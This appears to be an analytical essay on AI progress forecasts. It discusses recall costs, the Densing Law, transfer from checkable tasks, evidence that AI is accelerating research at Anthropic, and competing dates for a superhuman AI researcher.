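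The cost of recalling obscure facts may fall more slowly. At the rate Li measured, a developer can match last year's recall with a model only about 1.25 times smaller, or 1.8 times at the upper end of the confidence interval. For the cost to fall tenfold, the remaining factor of 6 to 8 would have to come from something other than smaller models.

Some of the fall in the cost of recall could come from models that use only a small part of their network for each token, since recall depends mainly on the network's total size. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token does roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of one that uses them all. But developers can't repeat that saving every year, and the whole model still has to fit in memory. Researchers could track how fast the cost is falling by recording, every few months, the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed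 score on Li's questions.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

The most optimistic forecasts assume that training on problems with checkable answers also makes models better at problems without them. *The Promise of Reasoning Models* supports part of this. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and an efficient way to grade them, so the essay predicts the fastest progress on what it calls pure reasoning tasks, where the training data already contain most of the relevant knowledge and a program or another model can judge the answers.

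This category is wider than mathematics and programming. The essay's example is Paul Grice's 1975 paper *Logic and Conversation*, which many philosophers consider a strong argument although nobody can prove it correct. If good work is easy to recognise, a model can learn from a judge instead of a proof checker. According to the essay, models could therefore improve greatly at legal writing, theoretical research and financial modelling.

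But philosophers have had decades to discuss Grice's paper, while a judge used in training has to recognise good work immediately. Thomson Reuters' trained scoring model could barely distinguish better legal and research drafts from worse ones, which is discouraging. The TasteVal results are more encouraging, because models have rapidly improved at choosing experiments, although they usually saw a score after each one.

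The essay gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would outperform top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. The mathematics results of 2026 make that estimate look cautious. The essay also predicted that AI's ability to do most paid work would lag far behind. For example, instructions for using video-editing software are easy to find, but the judgement needed to make a cut look right is rarely written down, and feedback on it is slow and expensive. For similar reasons, the essay did not expect reasoning models to automate all of AI research within a few years.

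### Why knowledge might set the pace

Li thinks many people draw the wrong conclusion from the Densing Law, the observed trend that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can shrink the last two groups, but each fact that can't be deduced still needs its own space.

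Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and uses half of them to store facts. At the Densing Law's rate, everything else would fit into about 5 billion parameters a year later, so the whole model would need about 55 billion. After another year it would still need just over 50 billion. A test of reasoning alone would show more than a hundredfold improvement in efficiency over those two years, although the whole model had shrunk only by about half.

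Li also offers an explanation for why each gain in recall takes a tenfold increase in model size. A few facts appear very often in text and a huge number appear rarely. Larger models learn rarer facts, and recall rises by a similar amount each time model size is multiplied by the same factor. If a job depends on rare facts, forecasts based on reasoning tests will be too early, and model size and training data will be better guides.

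It is less clear how many jobs depend on obscure facts. Li measured how much models can recall, but not how useful that recall is, and a model can look up many obscure facts in seconds. The argument applies best when a model needs background knowledge to identify what to look up, as in the difficult medical cases, or when nobody has written the information down.

### Learning by experiment

If the knowledge an AI system needs doesn't exist yet, the system may be able to produce it. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (Cotton-Barratt, 2025) distinguishes crystallised from fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is how well a system performs with very little thinking, and fluid intelligence is how much better it performs when it thinks as much as it can. A system with both can think or act, add what it learns to its store of knowledge, and start the next round from a better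 position.

AlphaGo completed this loop in Go. According to Cotton-Barratt, the language models of early 2025 were on the verge of completing it more generally, but unclear feedback and the huge range of possibilities held them back. He expects stored knowledge to stay important even for systems far more intelligent than people, because working everything out again each time is inefficient. He imagines a "naive genius" that reasons better than any human but knows only what people knew in the year 600. Such a system would have to discover a great deal before it could design a modern drug.

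In a comment on the essay, Oliver Sourbut stresses that the loop depends on well-chosen experiments, and that people get better at choosing them through practice in a particular field. A physicist with excellent judgement can't simply take over a biology laboratory. If AI systems have the same limitation, the loop could run quickly in one field and hardly start in another.

The speed of research also depends on how long experiments take. If each round takes one month of thinking and three months of laboratory work, making the thinking a hundred times faster shortens the round from four months to just over three. AI research has a big advantage because many of its experiments run entirely on computers and finish in hours or days.

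### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

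Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

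For the overall rate of progress to double, researchers' own work has to speed up much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as the product of training computation and software efficiency. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

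Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment computation).

With no extra computation for experiments, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

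Lifland and colleagues compare several methods of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They also have to forecast research judgement, which they call research taste, and they assume that it rises as AI models improve. In the middle case of their main model, restricted to fit the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026.

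| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Use the main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company.

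### If judgement improves more slowly than coding

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an earlier forecast from the same group, uses a simple model in which it is easy to see what depends on judgement. The model forecasts when AI will replace human programmers at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every 5 months, and that full automation corresponded to a speed-up of 20 times. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

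If research judgement has equally far to go but each doubling takes 10 months, AI would still replace the programmers in May 2028 but could not replace the researchers until early 2030. AI that outperforms experts in every field would be delayed at least as much, since many of those fields have slower feedback than AI research. The speed-up that Anthropic already gets from AI would not change.

People who expect superintelligence later often accept that AI will automate AI research but dispute the next step. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Project treats expertise in all other fields as just another milestone of AI research. If progress in those fields has to wait for new data from the outside world, METR's findings are little help in predicting when it will come.

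### How strong the evidence of acceleration is

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where search works best, so it is a weak guide to judgement in open domains.

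Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that extra computation for experiments may explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in computation for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling the computation for experiments halves the gain in labour needed for the same progress. A company whose researchers were becoming more productive would have good reason to give them more computation for experiments.

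Estimates of that gain in labour vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI asked about the advantage over an older model, GPT-5.2, so the speed-up over working without AI must be larger.

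AI also looks much less capable in figures from real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. The gap shrinks to 33 times when Naam compares matching models, and some of the rest could come from impossible tasks. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible, no agent can complete 80% of them.

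OpenAI's agents do better when the standard of reliability is lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If every task had that chance of success and staff could easily recognise a good result, they would get at least one from five independent attempts about 95% of the time. If nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, the extra attempts are of little use. The agents also failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run models, so even coding isn't ahead on every kind of task.

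The AI Futures Project's record doesn't show whether its new forecast is too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the 1.7-fold speed-up, if correct, is five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives then or only if it doesn't.

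OpenAI's own target is later. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.
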